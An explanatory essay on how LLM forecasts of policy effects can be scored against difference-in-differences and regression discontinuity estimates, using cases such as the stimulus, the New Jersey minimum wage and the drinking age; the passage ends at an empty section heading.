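# Judging AI forecasts of policy effects against difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity and instrumental variables estimates

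## What a forecast of a policy's effect is checked against

A forecast of a policy's effect predicts how much the policy will change some outcome, meaning the value the outcome will take if the policy goes ahead minus the value it would take otherwise. Budget offices and academic economists have made such forecasts for decades. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now make them too, and researchers have begun to score them. For most policies, researchers can check a forecast only against a study's estimate of the effect. AI researchers often call this figure the "ground truth". "Reference answer" is a more cautious name, since the figure is itself an estimate.

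### Outcomes and effects

You can check a forecast of an outcome, such as "unemployment will be 7% at the end of next year", against the figure the statistical office publishes. No statistical office publishes the figure you would need to check a forecast of an effect, such as "the new law will lower unemployment by 1.8 points".

In January 2009, weeks before Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act (ARRA), the incoming administration's economists forecast that US unemployment in the fourth quarter of 2010 would be about 7.0% with a package of spending and tax cuts and about 8.8% without one. The actual rate was 9.6%, as Theodossiou and Hipple (2011) reported for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Unemployment remains high in 2010*, so the forecast of the outcome was 2.6 points too low. The forecast of the effect, −1.8 points, can't be checked in the same way because nobody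 could observe what the unemployment rate would have been without the package.

| Unemployment without the law (unobserved) | Effect of the law, given 9.6% with it | Forecast of −1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | +0.8 points | wrong direction |
| 9.6% | 0 | too optimistic by 1.8 |
| 11.4% | −1.8 points | exactly right |
| 12.4% | −2.8 points | too pessimistic by 1.0 |

The observed unemployment rate of 9.6% fits every row. In *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?*, Feyrer and Sacerdote (2011) therefore allowed that the stimulus may have worked while underlying conditions were much worse than anyone had predicted. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws for the US Congress, later estimated in *Estimated Impact of ARRA Employment and Economic Output* (2011) that the law had lowered unemployment by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. That implies a rate of 10.3% to 11.5% without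 the law, and the January forecast falls inside this range. This is weak confirmation, because CBO built its range from economic models and evidence on earlier policies. Its director had conceded the previous August that "the new data add only limited information" about the law's impact. Checking a forecast against an estimate from the same model mostly compares the model with itself, and Feyrer and Sacerdote complained that most verdicts on the stimulus, favourable or not, came from the same models people had already used to argue for or against it.

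Occasionally it is obvious what would have happened without the policy. Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug benefit, was a new programme, so its spending without the law would have been zero and its actual spending could be compared directly with the forecast. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* (2013), CBO's director, Doug Elmendorf, reported that the office had projected a net cost of $552 billion through 2013 and now expected $358 billion, about 35% less. Elmendorf called this a relatively rare case. Most laws modify existing programmes, and it is then "often difficult or impossible" to say, even in retrospect, how much of the spending the new law caused.

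Skill at forecasting outcomes does not guarantee skill at forecasting effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older LLMs predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries answered questions about climate change, with and without various persuasive messages. On individual answers, the models' average error was 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 of two simple regressions. On the effects of the messages, the models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that best reproduced individual answers, the error on effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. This can happen because the predicted effect is the difference between the predictions with and without the message. A model that puts everybody ten points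 too high in both conditions still gets the effect exactly right, while a small error that differs between the two conditions can be larger than a small effect.

### Potential outcomes and average effects

Statisticians define a policy's effect using potential outcomes. For each person (or firm, or state), Y(1) is the outcome with the policy, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". If a fourth grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, nobody can observe how the same child would have done that year on the standard one. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so a question about "the effect of the new programme" is incomplete unless it specifies what the child would otherwise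 get.

Statisticians therefore estimate average effects instead of individual ones. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a whole population. It equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), and different people can provide information about each mean. The average effect on the treated is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over only those who got the policy.

The average effect on the people a policy treats can differ a good deal from the average effect on everybody. In an invented example, a quarter of the unemployed join a training programme. It raises their earnings from $12,000 to $14,000 a year, and would raise the earnings of the rest from $20,000 to $21,000. The average effect on the treated is $2,000. The average effect on all the unemployed is a quarter of $2,000 plus three quarters of $1,000, or $1,250. A forecast of $1,250 and a study estimate of $2,000 may both be right, because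 they have different estimands, the exact quantities they try to measure. An estimand specifies which effect, on which outcome, for which people and over which period.

An analyst who sees only that trainees earn $14,000 and everyone else earns $20,000 might conclude that training lowers earnings by $6,000 a year. That −$6,000 is the sum of the real effect on the trainees (+$2,000) and the gap that would have existed anyway (−$8,000). Economists call the second part selection bias. It is a case of confounding, which arises when something influences both who gets the policy and the outcome. The example is realistic. Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022), in *Labour by Design*, note that trainees tend to have less education and lower past earnings than other people, so a programme that works can look harmful.

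Any estimate can therefore be off in two ways:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and its long-run average that arises by chance from which people were studied. The standard error summarises its typical size. If earnings have a standard deviation of $10,000 and a study compares two groups of 200, the standard error of the difference is about $1,000. With 20,000 people in each group, it drops to about $100. Bias is the systematic difference between the study's long-run average estimate and the true value of its estimand. A larger sample does not reduce bias, so the naive comparison above would tend to get closer to −$6,000 as its sample grew.

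Dollars, test points and percentage points are on different scales, so researchers who want to pool forecasts usually convert each effect to a standardised effect by dividing it by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. The $1,250 becomes 0.125 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation depends on how common the outcome is. A five-point rise in employment is 0.1 SD if half the group would otherwise work, and about 0.17 SD if a tenth would. After conversion, the reference answer also depends on the standard deviation, which researchers have to find or reconstruct.

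### The randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns the policy by lot. Assignment therefore doesn't depend on how educated or desperate people are, so the two groups have the same average Y(0) except for chance, and the −$8,000 in the example becomes zero on average. The difference between the groups' mean outcomes then estimates the average effect among the participants, with an error whose size the analyst can calculate. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) says trials have a special standing because the researcher knows the rule that determined who got the policy. In every other kind of study, the researcher has to argue for some account of that rule.

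This makes the trial the usual standard for comparison. But a small trial can give an estimate far from the true effect through sampling error alone. Any trial also estimates the effect only for its participants, at the scale tested. The standard analysis assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the policy. That is plausible for a few hundred trainees, but much less so when a government trains everybody and the graduates compete for the same jobs.

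Many policies are never tested in a randomised trial. Hull and colleagues find it hard to imagine officials agreeing to raise the minimum wage at random in some areas and not others. A law that takes effect everywhere on the same day leaves no comparison group. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) shows how this affects tests of AI. It compares LLM forecasts with results that economists published after the models' training data ended. Of the 39 papers that met its paper-level criteria, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two studied policies of the kind legislatures vote on, namely school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

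### The forms a forecast can take

The least demanding forecast gives only the direction of an effect. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, drew 40 policies from published research and for 26 of them asked LLMs to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Checking such a forecast requires the sign of the estimated effect and a rule for what counts as "no change". Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, built a much larger test from 2,595 economics and finance papers and labelled an effect "None" when the paper reported no statistically significant effect. By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. Larger studies tend to have smaller standard errors, so the label depends on the size of the study as well as the effect of the policy. For example, an estimated rise of two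 points counts as positive if the standard error is 0.5 and as "None" if it is 1.5.

One can instead classify outcomes by the size of the change. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for questions about rule changes in the fact-checking system of the Chinese platform Weibo. It uses a statistical model to extrapolate activity from before each change and counts later activity within 20% of that projection as "stable". The researchers chose 20% after looking at how many cases fell into each class, and got 11 decreases, 13 stable cases and 16 increases. A band of 10% or 30% could have produced a different answer key for the same events.

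A forecast can also give the size of an effect, such as "the programme will raise employment by 3 percentage points". The reference answer must then match the question on the intervention, people, outcome, period and unit. It also needs a standard error, because even a perfect forecast of the true effect will differ from a noisy estimate of it. Matching is laborious, and Vivalt kept only 1,459 of 14,103 questions written from study plans because the rest lacked a usable, standardised and sufficiently close result. Vivalt asked LLMs for the number directly. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead had a model simulate how Americans would respond under each condition of 70 survey experiments, and used the difference in simulated answers between conditions as the forecast.

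The most informative form of forecast is a range with a stated probability. Vivalt asked each model for a 10th and a 90th percentile, between which the result should fall 80% of the time. Testing such a claim requires many reference answers and a decision about whether the range is supposed to contain the true effect or the study's estimate of it. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a policy's true effect lies between 0 and 0.2 SD. If the study used as the reference answer has a standard error of 0.1 SD, the 80% range for the estimate it will report runs from about −0.06 to 0.26 SD, assuming both uncertainties are normally distributed. Vivalt told the models to allow for sampling variability, so their ranges are for reported estimates. Someone who read them as ranges for the true effect would think the models less certain than they are.

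### When there was no lottery

When a policy has not been tested in a randomized trial, its forecast is generally checked against an estimate from difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity or instrumental variables. Each of these designs uses a comparison group that researchers did not create themselves.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an outcome over time in a group that got the policy with the change in a group that did not. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the policy, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

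Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff that decides who gets the policy, such as a test score or an income limit. The two groups should be similar, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the policy's effect on people near it.

An instrumental variable changes who gets the policy and affects the outcome only through that change. Feyrer and Sacerdote used the seniority of a state's delegation in the House of Representatives. More senior delegations brought their states more stimulus money, and they assumed that seniority was unrelated to economic conditions in the state.

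The phrases "should be" and "took to be" in those descriptions mark identifying assumptions, which are claims about the world that must hold for the design to recover the causal effect. Researchers can gather evidence for them, but the decisive part usually concerns what would have happened without the policy, which nobody observed. If an assumption fails, the estimate is biased, and its standard error does not reflect that bias.

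Estimates of the stimulus's effect on jobs depended heavily on these choices. Feyrer and Sacerdote estimated one additional job for every $170,000 of spending when they compared states with one another, and about one for every $400,000 when they followed states month by month. A forecast of $280,000 per job would have been too high by the first estimate and too low by the second. Neither estimate quite measures the national effect, which is what the administration had forecast. Money spent in one state creates some jobs in others, and a comparison between states misses any rise in confidence across the whole country, so Feyrer and Sacerdote thought their estimates probably understated the total effect. Their estimates were modestly below the administration's forecast, but the forecast was well within their confidence interval, the range of values (usually about two standard errors either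 side of the estimate) that are reasonably compatible with the data.

The reference answer has its own estimand, assumption and error, all of which affect a forecaster's score. Yanjie He acknowledges that future research may revise some of the "ground truths" among the 40 cases, such as the effect on violent crime of laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The answer key lists that effect as an increase, so a model that answers "decrease" loses the point even if the key is wrong.

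## Difference-in-differences

On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while the minimum in neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. Their study became the standard textbook example of difference-in-differences, and other economists soon disputed it.

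| Full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
| New Jersey's change minus Pennsylvania's | | | +2.76 |

(The rounded figures give 2.75. A part-time worker counts as half a job.)

New Jersey's restaurants were smaller before the rise, so comparing the two states afterward would mix the policy's effect with that gap. Comparing New Jersey before and after would mix it with the effect of the recession that was shrinking restaurants in the region. Subtracting the other state's change from New Jersey's removes both, provided that the recession would have reduced employment at the average restaurant by the same number of jobs in each state. The estimated effect was a gain of 2.76 jobs per restaurant (about 13%, with a standard error of 1.36 jobs), whereas conventional theory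 had predicted a loss.

### The parallel trends assumption

For a treated group T and a comparison group C, the calculation is:

estimate = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Only "T after" is an average of Y(1), the outcome with the policy. The other three are averages of Y(0). Now add and subtract the average Y(0) that the treated group would have had afterwards, which nobody observed. Sampling error aside, the estimate splits into two parts:

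estimate = average effect on the treated + (change in Y(0) for T − change in Y(0) for C)

The second part is the bias. The parallel trends assumption sets it to zero:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | T] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | C]

Difference-in-differences requires that, without the policy, the outcome would have changed by the same amount on average in both groups. The groups may differ in any way that adds a constant to the outcome, but not in ways that affect it more in one period than the other. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains this restriction.

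The estimate depends on how employment at New Jersey's restaurants would have changed without the minimum-wage rise. If they would have lost 2.16 jobs each, as Pennsylvania's did, the effect is 2.76 jobs per restaurant. If they would have lost only 1.16, the estimate is one job too high, and if they would have gained 0.59 anyway, the policy had no effect. Card and Krueger found that unemployment rose more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania during 1992, which suggests that New Jersey's restaurants would have done worse than Pennsylvania's and that the estimate is, if anything, too low. They also found that New Jersey restaurants already paying $5.00 or more, which had little reason to react to the law, lost 2.16 jobs each, compared with 2.28 at Pennsylvania restaurants with data from both surveys.

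The derivation also treats "T before" as an outcome without the policy. New Jersey had passed its law two years earlier, so restaurants could have cut staff in advance, which would make the "before" figure too low and the estimate too high. This risk was probably small because the increase was still uncertain. The legislature tried to phase it in during March 1992, and Card and Krueger did not know when they planned their survey whether the $5.05 rate would take effect.

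### The dispute over the payroll records

Neumark and Wascher's *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* repeated the comparison with payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. In these records, employment in New Jersey fell by a statistically significant 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania, whereas the telephone survey implied a rise of 17.6% for comparable restaurants. Changes in employment also varied three times as much in the survey as in the payroll records, which suggested that managers had given inaccurate answers on the phone.

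Card and Krueger (2000), in a reply also titled *Minimum Wages and Employment*, obtained the records that employers file with the government for unemployment insurance, which showed about as much variation as the survey had. They also pointed out that random misreporting does not bias the comparison if it is equally common in both states. They criticised the rival sample, noting that the Employment Policies Institute, a lobbying organisation supported by restaurants, had collected the first part of it, and that one Burger King franchisee had supplied all the Pennsylvania data in that part.

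| Data | Estimated effect per restaurant | Standard error | Label in a test of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey, part-timers counted as half | +2.76 | 1.36 | increase |
| Telephone survey, every worker counted as one | +2.41 | 1.32 | none |
| Government records, same Pennsylvania counties | +0.54 | 1.02 | none |
| Rival payroll sample, all | −0.85 | 0.49 | none |
| Rival sample, the institute's part | −1.28 | 0.63 | decrease |
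| Rival sample, Neumark and Wascher's part | −0.05 | 0.61 | none |

(The rival sample measures jobs as weekly payroll hours divided by 35. Some units in the government records cover more than one restaurant.)

The breakdown of the rival sample comes from Card and Krueger, who were one party to the dispute. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998), they also reported that the difference between the states in that sample disappeared once they allowed for whether restaurants filed their hours weekly, fortnightly or monthly. But their own estimate also fell when they used the government's data, from a gain of more than two jobs to a gain of half a job. They concluded that the minimum wage increase had "little or no systematic effect" on fast-food employment.

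All six rows describe the same law, the same industry and almost the same months. If a test asks only for the direction of the effect, a forecaster could score the point by answering "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change", depending on which row the examiner used. The disagreement came mostly from the data rather than the design, so defending parallel trends more carefully would not have prevented it.

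The government records are the best basis for a reference answer because they cover all the restaurants in the chosen chains. They give an effect of +0.7% with a standard error of 2.9%, or a range of roughly −5% to +6%. That range rules out a forecast of a 10% fall, but it is too wide to show whether a forecast of −2% or +2% is more accurate. It also just includes the 4.6% fall in the rival study. Later researchers therefore stopped relying on a single border. Reich, Bhatt and Sosinskiy credit a 2010 study by Dube and colleagues with turning the New Jersey comparison into a general method, based on the argument that neighbouring areas tend to experience the same economic shocks.

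### Why matching past trends do not prove the assumption

Card and Krueger's survey had only one period before the policy. With several, a researcher can check whether the two groups were already moving together, usually with an event-study plot. The plot shows the gap between the groups in each year, minus the gap in the year just before the policy. If the points for earlier years are close to zero, researchers usually consider parallel trends plausible.

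Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined how much reassurance researchers can take from seeing similar trends in both groups before a policy. Roth found 70 papers with plots of these trends in three leading economics journals and could use the data from 12. For each, Roth calculated how steep a steady divergence between the groups would have to be for the usual check to catch it 80% of the time. A divergence that steep often produced a bias about as large as the effect the paper had reported, and sometimes larger. With divergences that the check would catch half the time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

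A simple case shows why the check is weak. Suppose the policy has no effect, and there is one point a year before the reference year and one a year after, each with a standard error of 1. If the groups drift apart by 1.96 a year, the earlier point averages −1.96, and the check detects the drift only half the time. The later point averages +1.96, so the study also reports a significant effect half the time, when it should do so 5% of the time.

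Discarding the studies that fail the check can increase the average bias of those that remain. In the example, a study passes when chance has pushed its earlier point up towards zero. Both points are measured against the same reference year, so an unusually low value in that year pushes both up. If the errors in the three years are independent and equally large, the average bias among the studies that pass is about 2.36 instead of 1.96. The bias was also larger after passing in most of Roth's 12 papers. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), keeping only the studies that pass raised the rate of false positives. With 1,000 units, the check detected a drift of 0.05 SD per period 63% of the time. Over four periods, that drift adds up to 0.2 SD, which would be a respectable effect for many policies.

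Econometricians have proposed better checks. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes a test that a study passes only if its data show that any divergence between the treated and control groups before the policy was negligible. That test cast doubt on the published effect in a well-known study of police and car theft in Buenos Aires. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) offers a check that does not worsen the bias among studies that pass, if the errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated over time. State-by-year data often violate that condition.

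Trends that were parallel before a policy might not have stayed parallel without it. People often enter training programmes after an unusually bad year, for example, and their earnings would have partly recovered without any training, even if they had tracked everyone else's for a decade before that. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) shows that the parallel trends assumption always restricts how people or governments come to adopt the policy and how their outcomes evolve, and concludes that tests of past trends cannot establish it. Researchers therefore need to know why these states acted when they did. A state that liberalised divorce because divorces were already rising is a poor candidate for this method, even if the rise was too recent to show up in the plot.

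### Bounds when trends are nearly parallel

Nobody can show that trends would have been exactly parallel, so Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, ask how far from parallel they could have been. Write δ_t for the gap in year t that is due to diverging trends and not to the policy. One of their restrictions limits how fast this gap can change after the policy, compared with the fastest change seen before it:

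|δ_(t+1) − δ_t| ≤ M̄ × (largest yearly change before the policy)

Suppose the gap never moved by more than 0.5 points in a year before the policy, and the estimated effect in the policy's first year is 2 points. Setting M̄ = 1 assumes that the forces pulling the groups apart were no stronger after the policy than before. The bias in the first year is then at most 0.5 points, so the effect lies between 1.5 and 2.5 points, before allowing for sampling error. By the second year, the bias could be as large as 1 point. The first-year range reaches zero when M̄ = 4, which is called the breakdown value. The moderndid software guide *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis* calls M̄ = 1 a natural benchmark.

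The other main restriction suits groups that were already drifting apart steadily. It assumes the drift continues, with its slope changing by at most M from one period to the next. With M = 0, the researcher extends the old drift in a straight line and subtracts it from the estimate.

Mendez (2026), in *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, applies both to the expansion of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data cover 2008 to 2015 for 38 states, 22 of which expanded the programme in 2014. The simple estimate is that expansion raised insurance coverage among low-income childless adults by 6.18 percentage points. The conclusion that coverage rose no longer holds when M̄ reaches 1.5 to 2, or when the slope may change by 1.5 to 2 points a year. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly safe, but its size is much less certain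 than a figure of 6.18 suggests. Someone scoring forecasts of the effect's size could use the whole range of plausible values as the reference answer, and not rank two forecasts that both fall inside it.

### Levels, percentages and logarithms

Suppose the comparison group's outcome goes from 10 to 20 while the treated group's goes from 40 to 60. If both groups would have gained the same amount without the policy, the treated group would have reached 50, so the effect is +10. If both would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 80, so the effect is −20. Economists often analyse the logarithm of an outcome, because equal changes in logarithms are equal percentage changes. When groups start from different levels and the outcome is changing, their trends can't be parallel in both levels and logarithms. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences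 and Event-Study Evidence*, stress that such choices matter in this design, while in ordinary regression a convenient approximation usually does little harm.

New Jersey and Pennsylvania started with similar employment per restaurant, so the choice between numbers and percentages matters less there. Pennsylvania's restaurants lost an average of 2.16 jobs each, or 9.3%. Applying that percentage to New Jersey instead of the number lowers the estimated effect from 2.75 jobs per restaurant to 2.48. How the percentage effect is averaged matters more. The 13% gain is the change in average employment. When Card and Krueger averaged the percentage changes of individual restaurants instead, the gain was 5% (standard error 5%), because larger restaurants had grown more. A forecast of "the percentage effect on employment" could refer to either figure.

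Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when a researcher can ignore the choice of scale. In essence, the population must consist of people whom the policy reached as if at random and people whose distribution of outcomes would have stayed the same over time without it. They tested this demanding condition by comparing American states that raised their minimum wages between 2007 and 2015 with states that did not. If the condition held, the share of people at each wage level would have changed equally in both groups without the increases. That would imply a negative number of workers earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour in the states that raised their minimum, which is impossible. For 2010 to 2015, they did not reject the condition.

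A forecast of a percentage change should be scored against a study that justifies parallel trends in percentage terms. Converting an estimate from jobs to per cent afterwards changes its unit, but the estimate still relies on the assumption that trends were parallel in the number of jobs. Dividing by a standard deviation does not cause this problem, because it rescales every outcome by the same factor.

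### When places adopt at different times

American states adopted unilateral divorce, and later right-to-carry gun laws, in different years. Economists call this staggered adoption. For decades they usually analysed it with two-way fixed effects, a regression that gives every state and every year its own constant:

Y_st = τ·D_st + γ_s + λ_t + error

Y_st is the outcome in state s and year t, and D_st is 1 once the state has the policy. γ_s absorbs lasting differences between states, and λ_t absorbs changes common to all states in a given year. τ is meant to be the policy's effect. With two groups and two periods, its estimate equals the result of the New Jersey calculation. When states adopt the policy at different times, the estimate can be badly wrong, even if trends are perfectly parallel.

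Suppose the outcome in two states would stay at 20 without the policy. The policy's effect starts at 2 and grows to 8 after a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (policy from year 2) | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Late state (policy from year 3) | 20 | 20 | 22 |

The three true effects are 2, 8 and 2, an average of 4. The regression gives −1, because here it is the simple average of two comparisons:

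1. From year 1 to year 2, the early state adopts and the late state has not yet done so. The early state gains 2 and the late state gains 0, so the estimate is 2. This is correct.
2. From year 2 to year 3, the late state adopts, and the regression uses the early state as its comparison group. The late state gains 2, but the early state gains 6 because its own effect is still growing. The estimate is 2 − 6 = −4.

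The regression treats the growth of the early state's effect as if it were an ordinary trend and subtracts it from the late state's gain. If the effect had stayed at 2, both comparisons would have given 2 and the regression estimate would have been correct.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of such two-group comparisons. Researchers can list these comparisons and see how much weight falls on those that use already treated places as the comparison group. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille described the same failure by showing how the regression weights the treatment effects. In the example, it weights the three effects by +1, −½ and +½, so a larger effect in the early state's second year lowers the estimate. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proposed comparing places that change their policy with places that do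 not change theirs over the same period. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed estimating a separate effect for every group of adopters in every year, using only places that have never adopted or have not yet adopted as the comparison group. The researcher then averages these effects using explicitly chosen weights.

None of these methods works without an untreated comparison group. In the example, no state is untreated in year 3, so only the first effect can be estimated. If there were a third state that never adopted the policy, all three effects could be estimated. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, warns that the visual rules people learned on older event-study plots do not carry over directly to plots from some of the newer methods.

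Researchers disagree about how often this problem ruins published estimates. Abadie and colleagues, judging from two applications, consider it theoretically important but unlikely to derail studies in practice. Even so, in one of those applications, on divorce, a single estimate misses how the effect changed over time. With data for 1958 to 1998, the two-way regression gives −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year, with a standard error of 0.16, which suggests little or no effect. In the year-by-year estimates, unilateral divorce raised the rate by about 0.3 for the first seven years and eventually lowered it by about 0.4. Perhaps couples who had been waiting to separate did so quickly, and fewer were left to divorce later. A forecast of an early rise would get no credit if judged against the single estimate, even though the yearly estimates support it.

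### Placebo laws and standard errors

A factory closure or a housing boom can affect a state's wages for years, so ten yearly observations on one state contain much less information than ten independent ones. Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan used placebo laws to show how much this matters. They took real data on women's wages, picked states and starting years at random, pretended that those states had passed a law, and ran the usual regression. Because the laws were fictitious, a sound test at the 5% level would have produced a significant effect about one time in twenty, but the usual regression produced one far more often.

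Suppose every shock to a state lasts exactly five years. Five yearly observations then carry only as much information as one, so a standard error that treats them as independent is too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An estimate looks significant when it exceeds 0.88 true standard errors instead of 1.96, which happens about 38% of the time even if the policy has no effect.

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by state, which treats each state's whole history as one observation. This works well with many states but can't work with only two, as in the New Jersey study. That study's standard error of 1.36 reflects differences among restaurants. It omits the uncertainty from statewide events that affected only one of the two states, and surveying more restaurants would not fix this.

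A later episode suggests how large such events can be. In October 1996 the federal minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $4.75, which affected Pennsylvania but not New Jersey. Card and Krueger report that in the year to September 1997, fast-food employment grew by 10% in the Pennsylvania counties of their original study and by 2% in New Jersey. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a higher minimum wage raised employment by 8%, a conclusion Card and Krueger were unwilling to draw. If the increase did not have that effect, employment growth in the two states differed by several percentage points in a year for other reasons, which is more than the 4.6% fall that Neumark and Wascher had reported as statistically significant.

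### What the estimate measures and when it can mark a forecast

Difference-in-differences estimates the average effect on the treated group over the period studied. For New Jersey, this is the effect of raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 on employment at existing restaurants of four chains, seven to eight months later. The main estimate leaves out restaurants that never opened because of the law. Places often adopt a policy because they expect it to suit them, so its effect may be larger there than elsewhere. As with the stimulus, spillovers into the comparison group also distort the estimate. This would have happened if higher wages in New Jersey had drawn workers from Pennsylvania.

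Even when the forecast and the estimate concern the same effect, the study needs a comparison group that was untreated throughout. It also needs to explain why some places adopted the policy and others did not, and that explanation should give no reason to expect their outcomes to diverge without the policy. The study should report how large a divergence in earlier trends its data could have missed and how large a divergence would overturn the result, not just that earlier trends "did not differ significantly". It should cluster standard errors by state, or by whatever body adopted the policy.

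An examiner can use an estimate that meets these conditions to grade the size of a forecast effect. An estimate with a robust sign but a wide range, like the Medicaid estimate, can be used to grade the direction. The New Jersey estimates support neither a rise nor a fall, so an examiner could fairly use them, at most, to mark down a forecast of a large change.

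## Regression discontinuity

In regression discontinuity, a written rule with a cutoff decides who gets a policy. Researchers therefore know why some people got it and others didn't, whereas with difference-in-differences they have to argue about why only some places adopted a policy. Economists call the quantity in the rule, such as a person's age, the running variable.

### Deaths at the legal drinking age

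In 1983, 35 American states let some people under 21 buy alcohol. A 1984 federal law cut highway funds by 10% for states with a drinking age below 21, and by 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21, according to the lecture slides *Regression Discontinuity Design*. Since then, Americans have gained legal access to alcohol overnight, on their 21st birthday. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007, final version 2009) used this rule in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* to estimate how legal access affects deaths. They found that at 21 the number of days people drink rises by 21% and the death rate rises by 9%.

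In the textbook chapter *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Angrist and Pischke plot deaths per 100,000 people per year for each month of age, from two years before the 21st birthday to two years after. The rate falls slowly with age. The trend line for the months before the birthday reaches about 92 at the cutoff, and the line for the months after it starts at about 99. Using a regression, they estimate the jump at 7.7 deaths, or about 8% of the average rate of 95.

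| Cause of death | Estimated rise at 21 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 47% | 17% to 86% |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 17% | 10% to 25% |
| Suicide | 17% | 5% to 32% |
| Other external causes | 9% | −3% to 23% |
| Drugs | 7% | −8% to 26% |
| Homicide | 1% | −8% to 10% |

These percentages come from coefficients for the logarithm of deaths, as reproduced in the lecture slides. In the 2007 working paper, the figures were 30% for alcohol-related deaths, 14% for motor accidents and 15% for suicide, so the estimate used to grade a forecast can depend on which version of a paper the examiner uses.

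### The continuity assumption

Let X be the running variable and c the cutoff. The estimated effect is the difference between two limits:

effect at c = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the average outcome as x approaches the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as x approaches it from below. Just above the cutoff, researchers observe only Y(1), and just below it only Y(0). The same algebra as for difference-in-differences splits the difference into the effect and a bias:

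difference between the limits = average effect at the cutoff + jump in average Y(0) at the cutoff

Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw (2001), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, showed that the difference equals the average effect at the cutoff if the averages of Y(0) and Y(1) change continuously as x passes c. In the drinking example, this continuity assumption implies that people just over 21 would have died at the same rate as people just under 21 if alcohol had stayed illegal for them. People aged 19 and 22 may differ in other ways, as long as none of those differences appears suddenly at the 21st birthday.

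### Sorting across the cutoff

A cutoff gives people a reason to get onto the favorable side of it, which they can do if it depends on a teacher's marking rather than a date of birth. Suppose a scholarship requires 60 points. 100 students earn 59 and 100 earn 60, and without the scholarship both groups would average 50 on a later exam. Teachers then raise 20 promising students, who would average 58 on the later exam, from 59 to 60. The 80 students left at 59 would average 48, and the 120 now at 60 would average 51.3. A study comparing the two groups would estimate that the scholarship raised scores by 3.3 points, even if it had no effect.

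The uneven count, 80 against 120, reveals what the teachers did. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for such a jump in the density of the running variable, meaning the number of people at each value. McCrary found no sorting in elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't fine-tune their share of the vote, but did find it in votes held inside the House, where party leaders can count votes beforehand and delay a bill that would narrowly fail.

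A smooth density does not rule out sorting. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) shows that the test can detect harmful manipulation only under a further assumption about how people manipulate. If the teachers had also marked down 20 weak students from 60 to 59, each side would have had 100 students and the test would have detected nothing. The bias would still have grown, reaching 6.4 points if those 20 would have averaged 42. A researcher therefore still needs to know who sets the score and whether they know the cutoff when they set it.

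### Other things that change at the same point

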